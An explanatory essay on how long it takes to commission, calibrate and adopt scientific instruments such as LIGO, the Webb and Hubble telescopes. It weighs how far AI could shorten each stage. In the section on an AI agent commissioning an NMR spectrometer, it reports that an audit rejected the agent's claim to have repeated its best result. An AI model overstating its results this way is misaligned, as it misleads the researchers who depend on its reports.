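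Other faults depend on conditions that only the complete instrument produces. During the second observing run of the present LIGO detectors, commissioners tried raising the laser power at the Hanford, Washington, detector to 50 watts. According to *GWTC-4.0* (2025), a catalog of gravitational-wave detections, this brought no overall improvement because tiny spots on one mirror absorbed light. The team ran the detector at 30 watts instead.

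Trial assembly before shipping can expose some of these faults earlier. The builders of the Galileo telescope, a 3.5-meter Italian instrument in the Canary Islands, largely skipped it. In December 1996 they expected to finish commissioning around the end of 1997, but it took about 16 months longer. *The Commissioning Phase*, by Bortoletto, Benetti and colleagues, attributes the delay mainly to the lack of trial assembly. Nobody had previously mounted the supports for two of the mirrors on the telescope or tested the cabling with the final control system. The paper adds that some of the work done during commissioning was unfinished construction.

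One of the telescope's faults was easy to recognize but slow to fix. The telescope turns on a circular track with 24 fluid-filled bearing pads, spaced 15 degrees apart. In February 1998 the commissioners measured how hard the motors had to work and found a peak every 15 degrees, so one rough spot was evidently rubbing against each pad in turn. Software could have recognized that pattern within seconds, but someone still had to grind the track and every pad smooth, which took until March or April.

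### The rework cycle and its arithmetic

A rework cycle starts when a test gives a result it shouldn't. The builders diagnose the fault by making it happen again and changing one thing at a time until they know the cause. They redesign the faulty part and order a new one, which usually means another wait in the supplier's queue. When it arrives, they install it, realign whatever they disturbed and repeat the test. If the cycles follow one another, the total is

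number of cycles × (diagnosis + redesign + remaking + retesting)

Suppose diagnosis takes 3 weeks, redesign 2, remaking 8 and retesting 4, and the project goes through four cycles:

| Case | Weeks per cycle | Cycles | Total (weeks) | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 4 | 68 | 1 |
| Diagnosis and redesign take 1 week instead of 5 | 13 | 4 | 52 | 1.3 |
| Half as many cycles | 17 | 2 | 34 | 2 |
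| Both improvements | 13 | 2 | 26 | 2.6 |

Making diagnosis and redesign five times faster would save 16 weeks, less than the 17 weeks saved by avoiding a single cycle. Even instant diagnosis and redesign would still leave 48 weeks. AI could therefore save more time by preventing faults than by diagnosing them quickly. It might simulate how parts affect one another before anyone makes them, or find several faults in the results of one test so that the builders can fix them together.

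A fast diagnosis also has to be correct, because a wrong one adds another cycle. Suppose AI shortens each cycle to 13 weeks but only four in five of its diagnoses are right. Fixing four faults would then take five cycles on average (4 / 0.8), or 65 weeks, only three weeks less than slower engineers who are always right.

The saving is much larger when a fix needs no new part. If a software fault takes 3 weeks to diagnose, 2 to correct and 1 to retest, cutting diagnosis and correction to 1 week in total shortens the cycle from 6 weeks to 2. Commissioning usually involves both faults that need new parts and faults that don't, so an estimator should list them separately.

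### How long LIGO took to reach its design sensitivity

LIGO has needed years of commissioning twice, for its initial detectors and for the advanced ones that replaced them. *The Detection of Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, written as construction entered its final year, projected that the initial detectors would have their planned sensitivity in about 2002 to 2004. According to *Gravitational Wave Detection by Interferometry (Ground and Space)* (2011), all three had achieved lock (the state in which the control system holds the mirrors steady enough for the detector to work) by early 2002. A review confirmed the target sensitivity only in November 2005, according to the American Physical Society's newsletter *Matters of Gravity* (2006).

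It therefore took nearly four years to get from a working detector to one that worked as well as promised. In about that time, the people commissioning it reduced the noise roughly a thousandfold, according to *Searches for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars* (2007). That is equivalent to halving the noise every five months.

The commissioners had to find many of the noise sources one by one because independent sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If one source has a strength of 10 and another 3, the total is √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4. Removing the weaker source lowers the total only to 10, which is hard to notice. The weaker source stands out only after someone has dealt with the stronger one.

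After a short first observing run in August and September 2002, the team made three main changes before the second run began in February 2003:

- They steadied the light beams that measure the angle of each mirror, which reduced noise below about 50 Hz.
- They replaced the electronics that push the mirrors into position, which reduced noise between about 50 and 200 Hz.
- They raised the laser power to reduce shot noise, the random variation in the number of light particles reaching the detector. This helped above about 200 Hz.

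At the other observatory, in Livingston, Louisiana, the team added a hydraulic system to isolate the detector from ground motion. An earlier issue of the American Physical Society's *Matters of Gravity* noted that the system would also allow commissioning during the day. Shortly before the fourth run in 2005, the best detector was within a factor of two of its goal.

Several sources of noise remained even at design sensitivity. *The path to the enhanced and advanced LIGO gravitational-wave detectors* (2009) lists ground motion and control noise at low frequencies and shot noise at high ones. At frequencies in between, it lists more control noise, thermal vibrations in the mirrors and their suspensions, and Barkhausen noise, which comes from tiny jumps in the magnetization of the magnets that move the mirrors.

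LIGO's initial detectors, by then partly upgraded, stopped observing in October 2010. The team replaced them with Advanced LIGO, which was meant to be ten times as sensitive, according to *Improving the Data Quality of Advanced LIGO* (2015). Advanced LIGO made the first detection of gravitational waves in September 2015.

The usual measure of progress is the range, the distance at which a detector could typically pick up the merger of two neutron stars. It is given in megaparsecs (Mpc), each about 3.3 million light-years. The figures below come from *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025), *GWTC-4.0*, *Sensitivity and Performance of the Advanced LIGO Detectors* (2020) and *LIGO Detector Characterization* (2026).

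| Time | Range |
|---|---|
| First run, 2015 | About 80 Mpc |
| End of the second run, 2017 | About 100 Mpc |
| Third run, by 2020 | About 134 Mpc at Livingston and 111 at Hanford |
| Fourth run, best values of 2024 | 171.5 Mpc at Livingston and 158.9 at Hanford |

The initial detectors had a range of about 15 Mpc, so a tenfold increase would be 150 Mpc. By that measure, Advanced LIGO reached its goal some time between 2020 and 2024, five to nine years after its first run. The measure is rough because the range depends on the noise at many frequencies. The later gains came partly from major upgrades that the team installed between the third and fourth runs (*Review of the Advanced LIGO gravitational wave observatories* (2022)).

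LIGO made its first detection when its range was about half what it later reached, so an instrument can produce important results long before commissioning ends. Estimated development time is therefore much longer when counted to design sensitivity than when counted to the first discovery.

Further work on a detector can also make it worse. *LIGO Detector Characterization* reports that neither LIGO detector regained its earlier sensitivity after a commissioning break from April to June 2025. Excess noise limited Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, throughout its part of the fourth run, from April 2024 to November 2025. Its median range was 53 Mpc, only 10 to 15% above its level for most of the previous run, according to *Advanced Virgo during the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA fourth observing run* (2026).

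Some improvements at LIGO needed no new hardware. After the second run, researchers used recordings from extra sensors to subtract noise from the data, which increased the detectors' range by 20% and let them cover about 1.7 times (1.2³) the volume of space. AI is well suited to this work because the data already exist and nobody has to remake a part.

### Faults in the James Webb Space Telescope

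The Webb telescope has a 6.5-meter mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court, which both folded up for launch. In December 2016 it seemed to be on schedule. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2016) reported that most of the major components had arrived and that launch was still due in October 2018, with six months of spare time in the schedule.

By June 2018 the launch date had moved to March 2021, 29 months later. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2019) puts the total delay since the 2009 plan at 81 months. The other 52 months date from before a new plan in 2011 and had causes such as poor management and badly timed funding. GAO links many of the later delays to specific faults:

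| Date | Fault | Cause | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Packing for shipment ruined a piece of the sunshield's boom | Handling | 3 weeks |
| April 2017 | Sensors that help monitor the fuel level failed | A technician applied too much voltage | 1.25 months, including some sunshield problems |
| May 2017 | Thruster valves leaked | Probably the wrong cleaning fluid | 2 months |
| October 2017 | The sunshield tore | Partly poor workmanship | 2 months |
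| April 2018 | Fasteners on the sunshield's cover came loose | A design change | 5.5 months |

Some of this time came out of the schedule's spare time, so the figures don't add up to the launch delay. The first four faults took about six months and came mostly from mistakes in handling and assembly, which AI design labor would probably not have prevented by producing better drawings or simulations.

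The fifth was a design fault caused by an earlier correction. Engineers had changed the fasteners to keep them from damaging the sunshield, but the nuts then failed to lock properly. The project could not test the cover realistically on its own, so the flaw appeared only when the spacecraft was tested with the kind of noise it would experience at launch. An AI check that caught the mistake in the design might have saved all 5.5 months. Once the cover had failed, AI could have shortened only the diagnosis and redesign.

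First-time tasks also took longer than expected. The first unfolding of the sunshield took 30 days longer than planned, and the project had to set aside up to three months to apply what it learned from the first folding. GAO warned that as assembly progressed, more tasks would have to be done in sequence, leaving fewer chances to solve problems in parallel.

The tests themselves set another limit. In 2017 the team sealed the telescope and its instruments in a vacuum chamber in Houston and cooled them to the temperatures they would reach in space. The test took about 100 days, according to NASA. *Off-Nominal Planning for the Cryogenic Vacuum Test* describes the three large practice tests and years of changes to the chamber that preceded it.

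Removing the air from the chamber and making the first warm checks took 8 days. Cooling took 32 days, the cold tests another 32, and warming 19. The final warm checks and refilling the chamber with air took 4 days. The team had to limit the rate of cooling and warming to avoid contaminating the instruments or overstressing the structure.

If a fault had forced the team to open the chamber and repeat the cold tests, getting back to the same temperature would have taken about 63 days (19 + 4 + 8 + 32) plus the repair, even with an instant diagnosis.

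### What AI has done on working hardware

The most direct evidence that AI can speed up commissioning comes from the Maryland group. Reed and colleagues gave an AI agent control of a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer. NMR spectrometers identify substances from the radio frequencies at which their atomic nuclei respond in a magnetic field. This one uses atomic defects in a diamond as its sensor and detects the signal from less than a nanoliter of water.

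The agent had 36 hours. The researchers told it the order of the eight commissioning steps and the safety limits, but it had to work out the magnetic field strength, the frequencies, and the length and timing of each pulse itself.

The agent, working without supervision, finished the first seven steps in about three hours and made its first scored measurement after 3.2 hours. The same commissioning takes an expert about 10 hours of focused work by hand, so the agent was about three times as fast. Automated sweeps through the settings take several days. The real speed-up may be larger, because experts rarely have 10 uninterrupted hours and the agent can repeat the job whenever the sample changes.

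The agent spent most of the remaining time improving precision. In its best 10-minute run, it measured the water's frequency, about 891.8 kHz, with an uncertainty of 0.97 Hz, or about one part in a million. The median uncertainty across the ten runs at the same settings was 1.47 Hz.

By then the main limit was drift. The water's frequency was more than 30 Hz higher after the microwaves that strengthen its signal had been off for at least half an hour. The agent linked the drift to these microwaves but spent most of the last five hours on tests that did not settle the cause. An independent audit rejected the agent's claim to have repeated its best result. The audit found that the agent had stopped lengthening one of the pulse intervals while the results were still improving.

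All the hardware already existed, and the agent changed only settings. The result is therefore good evidence for cycles in which remaking takes no time, but not for those that need a new part. If fixing the drift requires a different magnet mount or better temperature control, someone will have to make and install it.

Cai, Cheng and colleagues tested a wider range of skills in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026). Their benchmark, Q-DevBench, has 37 tasks from real physics experiments, such as finding the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. They ran ten combinations of language model and settings five times on each task, or 1,850 runs in total.

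The agents met 70 to 83% of the criteria for measurement, such as finding the instruments and collecting the data. They met only 28 to 46% of the criteria for analysis, such as choosing the right formula and calculating the answer. Analysis is closer to diagnosis than measurement is, so these scores suggest that the agents would often have misinterpreted the results even when they ran the right test.

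When Cai and colleagues gave the agents clean data and asked only for the analysis, the share of criteria the agents met rose by an average of 26 percentage points. One model went from 44% to 81%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the measurement session, which either distracted the agents or left them with poor data.

The benchmark probably underestimates current models. The newest it covers include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-codex, which are older than the models in the calorimeter and optical chip tests. But it may make laboratory work look too easy. Its simulated instruments mostly replay recorded data and don't drift, and a slow measurement doesn't count against the agent. Only two of the tasks involve calibration or choosing between physical models, and none requires repairing an instrument.

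At LIGO, AI has improved a control system that engineers had been tuning for years. The system has to push the mirrors hard enough to counteract slow ground motion, below about 3 Hz. But between 10 and 30 Hz, the sensors that measure the mirrors' angles produce mostly noise of their own. A controller that reacts to this noise shakes the mirrors and hides gravitational waves.

In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025), Buchli, Tracey and colleagues trained a neural network to avoid this. They measured how the Livingston detector responds and built a simulation from the results. The network then learned by trial and error, with separate scores for keeping the mirrors aligned and for not shaking them at the wrong frequencies. They multiplied the scores, so doing well on one could not make up for failing another. They also varied the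 simulated ground motion to prepare the network for real conditions.

On the real detector, the network reduced control noise between 10 and 30 Hz by a factor of more than 30, and by up to 100 at some frequencies, without further training. The live tests totalled well over an hour and covered only one of the many control loops, although it was the most difficult. Google DeepMind (2025), which developed the method with LIGO and an Italian institute, describes using it on all the mirror loops as a future possibility.

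A thirtyfold reduction in control noise doesn't make LIGO 30 times as sensitive, because other sources of noise remain. Buchli and colleagues point out that control noise was such a large obstacle that reducing the others would have gained little. Reducing it could therefore make later improvements worthwhile. They don't say how much labor or calendar time the method saved. The training simulation depended on measurements of the finished detector, so the team could not have done all this work before assembly.

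### Delays that remain when diagnosis is instant

In March and April 2019, an amplifier and a processor in the Webb telescope's communication system failed during preparations for a vacuum test. Engineers traced the processor fault to particular circuit cards but were still looking for the exact cause in October, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2020). AI might have shortened that search, but the project would still have needed to obtain replacements, open the spacecraft to install them, and test it again.

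By October the project had used 224 of its 293 spare days, and it estimated only a 12% chance of launching in March 2021. The contractor proposed to recover 46 days by simplifying the vibration tests and opening a large panel once instead of twice. A single opening would work only if both replacement parts were ready in time. AI could help find ways to combine work like this, but the date would still depend on whichever part was ready last. The telescope launched in December 2021.

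Some faults take time to appear. If the NMR spectrometer has to sit idle for half an hour before each test of its drift, nobody can do more than 48 tests a day. Random faults take even longer to check. A fault that occurs about once a week has a 5% chance (e⁻³) of not occurring for three weeks even if it hasn't been fixed. A team that wants to be 95% sure of a repair therefore has to watch the instrument for three weeks, however quickly it found the cause.

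Access to the instrument can also cause delays. LIGO and Virgo make major changes during breaks between or within observing runs, because the detectors can't collect normal data while people work on them. Virgo's team replaced a mirror in the spring 2025 break, which changed the best setting for another mirror. The team adjusted that second mirror in August and gained 1 to 2 Mpc of range. With instant diagnosis, the team could have made the adjustment sooner, but the replacement would still have had to wait for a break.

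Small laboratory instruments avoid many of these delays. The Oslo group could change its microscope's light sheet by moving a slit, without booking a vacuum chamber or interrupting other users. AI can shorten the work most when the parts are already on the bench and a test takes minutes, because diagnosis then makes up most of the cycle.

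## Calibrating against known standards

A commissioned instrument gives readings, such as a voltage or a number on a screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes readings, which describe the state of the instrument, from results, which describe the object being measured and come with a unit and an uncertainty. Calibration connects the two. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* divides it into comparing the instrument's readings with known values and then using that comparison to convert later readings into results. AI can do much of the analysis, but a large part of the calendar time is spent collecting enough data and waiting to see whether the instrument changes.

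### The procedure

The builders first choose a reference, an object or signal whose value they already know well. It should be several times as accurate as the instrument needs to be. Independent errors add in quadrature, as LIGO's noise sources do, so a reference with a quarter of the instrument's own uncertainty raises the total by only about 3% (√(1 + 1/16) ≈ 1.03).

The builders then measure the instrument's response over its whole working range, because an instrument can be right at two points and wrong between or beyond them. At each point they need to separate random error from systematic error. Random error differs from one reading to the next, so repeating the measurement reveals it as scatter. Systematic error shifts every reading in the same way, so repetition doesn't reveal it. To find it, the builders have to vary something that should make no difference, such as the reference,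 the operator or the order of the measurements, and see whether the result changes.

Some systematic errors are predictable enough to correct. For example, a measuring rod expands in a warm room, and a standard formula gives the correction. Each correction adds some uncertainty, which the builders include in the total. They repeat the calibration later to catch drift. Faster analysis can't shorten the wait between calibrations, just as it can't shorten the seven-day stability checks on Roman's detectors.

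The reference also needs to be calibrated, usually against a better one. JCGM's *metrological traceability*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, officially defines a result as traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of such calibrations connects it to a stated reference, with an uncertainty for each link. If three links have uncertainties of 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.2%, the result is uncertain by about 0.24%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) holds other organizations responsible for the traceability of their own results, so a laboratory that buys a NIST-calibrated lamp must still document the steps from the lamp to its own measurements.

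### Why small uncertainties take so long

If the noise in each reading is random and independent of the noise in the others, the uncertainty of the average falls with the square root of the measuring time:

uncertainty after T hours = uncertainty after 1 hour / √T

Each tenfold improvement in precision takes 100 times as long. An instrument with an uncertainty of 1% after one hour needs 100 hours to reach 0.1% and 10,000 hours, about 417 days, to reach 0.01%.

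Better hardware changes these times far more than better analysis does:

| Target uncertainty | Original instrument | Half the noise | A tenth of the noise | Ten times the light, limited by shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 0.1% | 100 hours | 25 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 0.01% | 417 days | 104 days | 100 hours | 42 days |

Measurement time falls with the square of the noise, so a design with half the noise needs a quarter of the time. The benefit of a brighter source depends on where the noise comes from. If it is shot noise, the relative uncertainty is 1/√N for N detected photons, so ten times the light gives the same precision in a tenth of the time. If the noise comes from the electronics and stays constant as the light gets brighter, ten times the light improves the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold and cuts the time to a hundredth.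 But brighter light can heat the optics or overload the sensor, as LIGO's commissioners found when they raised the laser power at Hanford.

Drift usually ends the improvement well before 417 days. Suppose the same instrument's readings drift steadily by 0.01% an hour. The average over T hours is then off by 0.005% × T from the value at the start, and the total error in percent is

√(1/T + (0.005 × T)²)

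The error is smallest after about 27 hours, at 0.24%. Continuing to measure for 100 hours raises it to 0.51%. Returning to the reference every few hours removes much of the drift but uses up measuring time. AI could save months here if it found a quieter or more stable design, but AI that only analyzed the readings faster would not change the 27 hours or the 0.24%.

### The wrong reference for Hubble's mirror

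Averaging measurements does not remove an error in the reference. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in April 1990 with a 2.4-meter main mirror that technicians had polished very precisely to the wrong shape. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces the mistake to a test device that the manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had assembled incorrectly.

Hubble's mirror is not part of a sphere, which makes its shape hard to test directly. Opticians test such mirrors with a null corrector, a set of lenses or mirrors that bends light so that a perfect mirror looks spherical. Any error in the mirror's shape then distorts a pattern of light and dark bands. Perkin-Elmer used a new type of null corrector with two small mirrors and a lens, whose spacing had to be correct to within 10 micrometers. The lens was 1.3 mm out of place, 130 times that tolerance.

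The investigators could not find records of the assembly, but they reproduced the most likely cause in the laboratory. The technicians set the spacing by reflecting light off the end of a metal rod. A cap over the end had a small hole to center the beam, and some of the cap's nonreflecting coating had broken away. The light apparently reflected off the bare patch instead of the end of the rod. The adjusting screws then did not reach far enough, so someone added spacers.

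The technicians polished the mirror until it matched this faulty template to within 0.014 wavelengths of light. The mirror's real error was about 0.4 wavelengths, nearly 30 times as large.

Two other tests had shown the problem. A device that imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror revealed an error in the null corrector. An older type of null corrector, made only of lenses, was used to measure the finished mirror's curvature and showed an error in the mirror. Perkin-Elmer dismissed both results because it considered these devices less accurate than the new null corrector. They were less accurate by design, but accurate enough to detect an error this large. The investigators found that the lens-only corrector was accurate to better than 0.02 wavelengths.

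The company and NASA had agreed to rely on a single test and rejected simple independent checks when cost and schedule were serious concerns. A full test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as building its optics, but NASA's investigators thought a much less demanding test could have caught an error that large.

Polishing of Hubble's mirror ended in April 1981, so the fault went unrecognized for nine years. After launch, the investigators needed only about five months to find it and publish their report. According to a lecture from Subaru Telescope (2016), by spring 1991 seven teams using independent methods had met to agree on the mirror's actual shape, so that others could make correcting optics. *Hubble's Vision Problem* recounts that the repair then had to wait for the first shuttle servicing mission in 1993. That mission took place in December, 44 months after launch.

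AI could have compared the test results within minutes and flagged the conflict. But some of Perkin-Elmer's staff were already concerned about the data, and their concern never reached the people who could have acted on it. An AI system told to treat the new null corrector as the most accurate device might also have explained the other results away. The warning would have saved those 44 months only if someone had then remeasured the spacing. The original rod was too long to fit into the assembled device, but a new one made in two pieces would have worked. In 1990 the investigators measured the spacing without taking the device apart.

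### When no standard is good enough

Hubble's builders ignored better references that were available. Calibration is harder when an instrument is more sensitive than any existing one or detects something never detected before, because there is no accepted value to compare its readings with.

The sociologist Harry Collins called this difficulty the experimenters' regress in 1985. To know whether a result is correct, scientists have to know whether the instrument works, but they judge that by whether it gives correct results. Collins argued that no formal test breaks this circle, and that scientists eventually agree through a kind of negotiation that depends partly on their careers and interests.

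Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves before LIGO. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large metal bars, but six other experiments found nothing. Weber's critics tested their own detectors by inserting acoustic pulses of known energy. Collins objected that such a pulse is only a surrogate for the real signal. A detector that responds to the pulse might still miss a real wave if the two act on it differently.

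The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disagrees. He sets out his reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he wrote with Slobodan Perovic, so its summary of Collins comes from an opponent. Franklin's case rests on several independent checks:

- The critics' detectors picked up the test pulses, while Weber's detector and analysis method did not.
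- The critics exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results.
- Weber suggested that real waves might produce longer pulses, which his own method would detect better. The critics looked for longer pulses and tried his method on their data, and still found nothing.
- Weber admitted a programming error that had created false coincidences between his two detectors. He had also reported coincidences in data that were actually taken four hours apart.

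Franklin thinks that together these checks gave physicists good reason to reject Weber's claim, though he doesn't claim that any of them guarantees a correct result. In his *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he adds that the gravitational-wave case is unusual, since in most experiments the surrogate is plainly adequate. Even Collins accepts that the circle is sometimes easy to break. A physicist he studied struggled to copy a powerful laser, but a working one could vaporize concrete, so everyone agreed on how to tell whether the copy worked.

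Franklin's reply is convincing about Weber, but Collins is right that a surrogate is useful only if there is a good argument that it resembles the real signal. Making that argument can require further experiments, so a new kind of instrument takes longer to calibrate than an improved version of a familiar one.

The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang uses the thermometer to show how scientists can make progress without starting from a trusted standard. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU's lecture notes on his book of the same name, explains that early makers marked 0 and 100 degrees at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between them evenly. But when a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature, the makers would have needed to know the true temperature already.

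In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the most accurate thermometer liquid by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give 50, and mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values. The calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton rejected this assumption, and testing it would have required a thermometer already known to be reliable.

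In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers that needed much less theory. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury in one kind of glass read 360.5 and in another 354.0. Two thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340. A thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by up to 3 degrees, so not every gas was suitable.

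Copies of an instrument could agree and still be wrong, because they could share a fault. Two types of instrument could also each pass Regnault's test and still disagree. Chang's answer is what he calls epistemic iteration. Scientists start with an imperfect standard, use it to learn more, and then use what they have learned to correct it.

An example from the later NYU notes shows how this can work in a single experiment. Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel's own temperature affected the result. Chang suggests starting with the vessel halfway between the two liquids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to that temperature and repeating. Suppose the liquids are at 20 and 80 degrees, the correct answer is 60, and the vessel contributes a tenth of the result. Starting at 50, the successive results are

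0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59, then 59.9, then 59.99

Each round reduces the error tenfold but can't begin until the previous one has finished, so improving a standard this way resembles a series of rework cycles. AI could shorten the thinking between rounds or make each round more informative, but the measurements would still have to follow one another.

### How LIGO calibrates a detector without a known gravitational wave

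LIGO's builders faced Weber's problem again, since nobody can produce a gravitational wave of known strength in a laboratory. They push one of the detector's mirrors with a known force instead. The photon calibrator does this with an extra laser, whose light presses on the mirror with a force of

F = 2P / c

where P is the laser's power and c the speed of light, if the light hits the mirror head-on. One watt gives about 7 billionths of a newton. By varying the power regularly, the calibrator makes the mirror move back and forth by a known amount. A 1% error in the laser power causes a 1% error in that movement, and eventually an error of about 1% in the distance to whatever produced a gravitational wave.

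This answers much of Collins's objection, because a change in one arm's length affects the detector the same way whether a calibrator or a gravitational wave causes it. The calibrator can't show that a particular signal came from space, so LIGO relies partly on comparing distant detectors for that.

The remaining problem is measuring the laser's power, and the standards for this were not good enough at first. *Improving the absolute accuracy of the gravitational wave detectors* (2018) reported that the power standards of different national institutes disagreed by a few percent. NIST then reduced the error of its standard from 0.44% to 0.31% at LIGO's request, according to *3G R&D* (2021), and planned to reach 0.05%. Work on the instrument thus led to a better standard for calibrating it, much as in Chang's account.

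For the fourth observing run, from May 2023 to November 2025, the detector teams set up a longer chain of calibrations. Two portable light sensors traveled between NIST, its German counterpart PTB, and the observatories (Bhattacharjee, Grimaud and colleagues, 2026, *Improved accuracy of the reference photon calibration standards*). Every few months, LIGO and Virgo each received a freshly calibrated sensor, compared their own reference sensor with it and sent it on. The Japanese detector KAGRA used a third portable sensor, which the LIGO team had calibrated.

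Over almost three years, the two institutes' results agreed to within their stated uncertainties of roughly 0.2%. The uncertainty of the observatories' reference sensors fell from 0.32% to almost a third of that, mostly because NIST had a new primary detector. But repeated comparisons at the observatories varied much more than the noise in each one could explain, so some systematic error remains unidentified. The teams needed three years to learn how stable the sensors were, and faster analysis could not have reduced that to weeks. Now that they have this record, they plan to use only one national institute in the next run, which will simplify the work.

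A second kind of calibrator, the Newtonian calibrator, provides an independent check. It is a spinning rotor with unevenly distributed mass, whose gravity pulls on the mirror. *A Tale of Two Calibrators* (Jones, Ross and colleagues, 2026) compares one at Hanford with the photon calibrator. The rotor pulled on a 40 kg mirror with a force of about 19 trillionths of a newton at twice the rotor's spin rate. At 23 Hz, this moves the mirror by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ meters, roughly a hundredth of the width of a proton.

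The team ran both calibrators at once, at frequencies 0.1 Hz apart, then swapped the frequencies in case the detector responded differently at each. They divided each half-hour of data into nine parts and averaged them, which cut the random uncertainty to a third of that for a single part. An earlier test had been too short to compare the calibrators well. The longer measurements revealed a consistent difference of about 0.5 to 1%, which more averaging would not remove. The difference is about as large as the uncertainty in the rotor's calculated force, 0.7 to 1%, so it doesn't show which calibrator is wrong.

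Virgo's team made its more accurate rotor system the main reference for the fourth run. *Calibration of the AdvancedVirgo+ Gravitational Wave Detector* (2026) gives the rotor system's uncertainty as about 0.12%, compared with 0.48% for Virgo's photon calibrators, which the team adjusted to match it.

Calibration errors do not yet limit what astronomers learn from gravitational waves, but they could with the next generation of detectors, for which some signals may be 1,000 times as strong as the noise. The noise would then leave an uncertainty of only about 0.1% in a signal's strength, so a calibration error of 0.5% would dominate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the waves themselves may eventually serve as the reference, because general relativity predicts their shape. That method is still much less precise than pushing the mirrors. It would also partly bring back Collins's circle,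 since a detector calibrated with general relativity could not provide a fully independent test of the theory.

### Automated calibration and the time it saves

The detectors now partly calibrate themselves while they observe. During the first part of the fourth run, LIGO's photon calibrators continuously added test signals at eight frequencies. Software compared the known movement with the detector's output and estimated the remaining error. *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA through the First Part* (2025) reports that LIGO's near-real-time data included these estimates for the first time and could therefore serve as the final version. *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA through the Second Part* (2026) describes the same method for the next part of the run.

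Virgo's software also corrects the known bias as the data arrive, because the Virgo team found before the run that the bias was stable enough. The programs that search for signals and locate their sources in the sky then don't need to account for calibration errors. The software delivers calibrated data in less than 10 seconds, so there is almost no wait between observing and having usable data. But it depends on the years of work that went into the power standards and rotors.

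There are few measurements of the time saved. The clearest comes from the Maryland group's NMR spectrometer, where an AI agent worked out the settings in about three hours, compared with ten for an expert. The task was mostly to find settings that worked, not to establish a traceable result.

If a calibration needs 100 hours of measuring and then 60 hours of analysis, instant analysis would make it 1.6 times as fast (160/100). Software that chooses the measurements could save more. Suppose an instrument's response is a straight line and the builders need its slope. Taking half the readings at each end of the range requires only a third as many readings as spreading them evenly to reach the same uncertainty, so 100 hours of measuring would become about 33. But readings at the ends alone can't show whether the response is curved, so an automated system would have to use some of the saved time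 to check the middle.

Data can also go unanalyzed for a long time. The measurements for Jones and colleagues' comparison took less than five hours in September 2020, but their paper is dated September 2026. The team may have had more urgent work for much of that time. AI could shorten such a gap considerably, and an earlier result would have given the team more time to investigate why the two calibrators disagreed.

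## From the first working instrument to routine use

Once the builders have calibrated an instrument, other scientists can take months or decades to adopt it, depending partly on which event counts as the end of adoption.

### Four ways to date adoption

A useful end point is one that two people would date in the same way. Four are practical:

- **The first result from a second laboratory** shows that the instrument works in other hands. The second laboratory should be independent of the first, unlike the London group, which built its OpenSPIM with two of the original designers.
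- **The first commercial model** usually has a clear date. But this end point misses designs that laboratories build for themselves, such as OpenSPIM.
- **A stated number of installations** measures how far the instrument has spread. The estimator should choose the number before looking at the data.
- **The first user without specialist training** comes closest to routine use, but nobody announces that event. The hours of training that a facility requires are a practical substitute.

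Two older instruments show how much the choice matters. A gas chromatograph separates a chemical mixture by carrying it as a gas through a coated tube, where its components move at different speeds. An electron microscope forms images with electrons instead of light and can show much finer detail. The dates come from Eric von Hippel's *The Sources of Innovation* (1988).

| Event | Gas chromatograph | Electron microscope |
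|---|---|---|
| First working device | 1952 | 1931 |
| Working in other laboratories | 1953–54, about two dozen homemade devices | By 1935, one in Belgium |
| First commercial models | 1954–55 | 1939 |

The gas chromatograph reached other laboratories within about two years of the first working instrument and the market within three. But that was 13 or 14 years after a 1941 paper proposed the method, and the idea probably went untested for much of that time. When one of the paper's authors suggested in 1952 that a younger colleague try building the device, the two published results the same year. An AI system that searched old papers for untested ideas might have saved more time than faster design.

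The electron microscope's time to commercial production also depends on which event we count from. Production began eight years after the first device, but only six years after a version first showed finer detail than a light microscope.

### What turns a prototype into a product

Von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know who develops new instruments. For a study published in 1976, he and his students traced 111 innovations in four types of instrument: gas chromatographs, NMR spectrometers, electron microscopes, and ultraviolet spectrophotometers, which analyze materials by the ultraviolet light they absorb. They counted as the innovator whoever first built a version that produced data published in a scientific journal.

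| Type of innovation | Users first | Manufacturers first | Unknown | Users' share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First instrument of its type | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Major improvement | 36 | 8 | 0 | 82% |
| Minor improvement (electron microscopes only) | 32 | 14 | 17 | 70% |
| Total | 72 | 22 | 17 | 77% |

Even if manufacturers had been first in all 17 unknown cases, users would still have been first in 65% of all cases. A more serious limitation is that the study includes only innovations that later sold successfully, so it can't show how many instruments built by users never reached the market.

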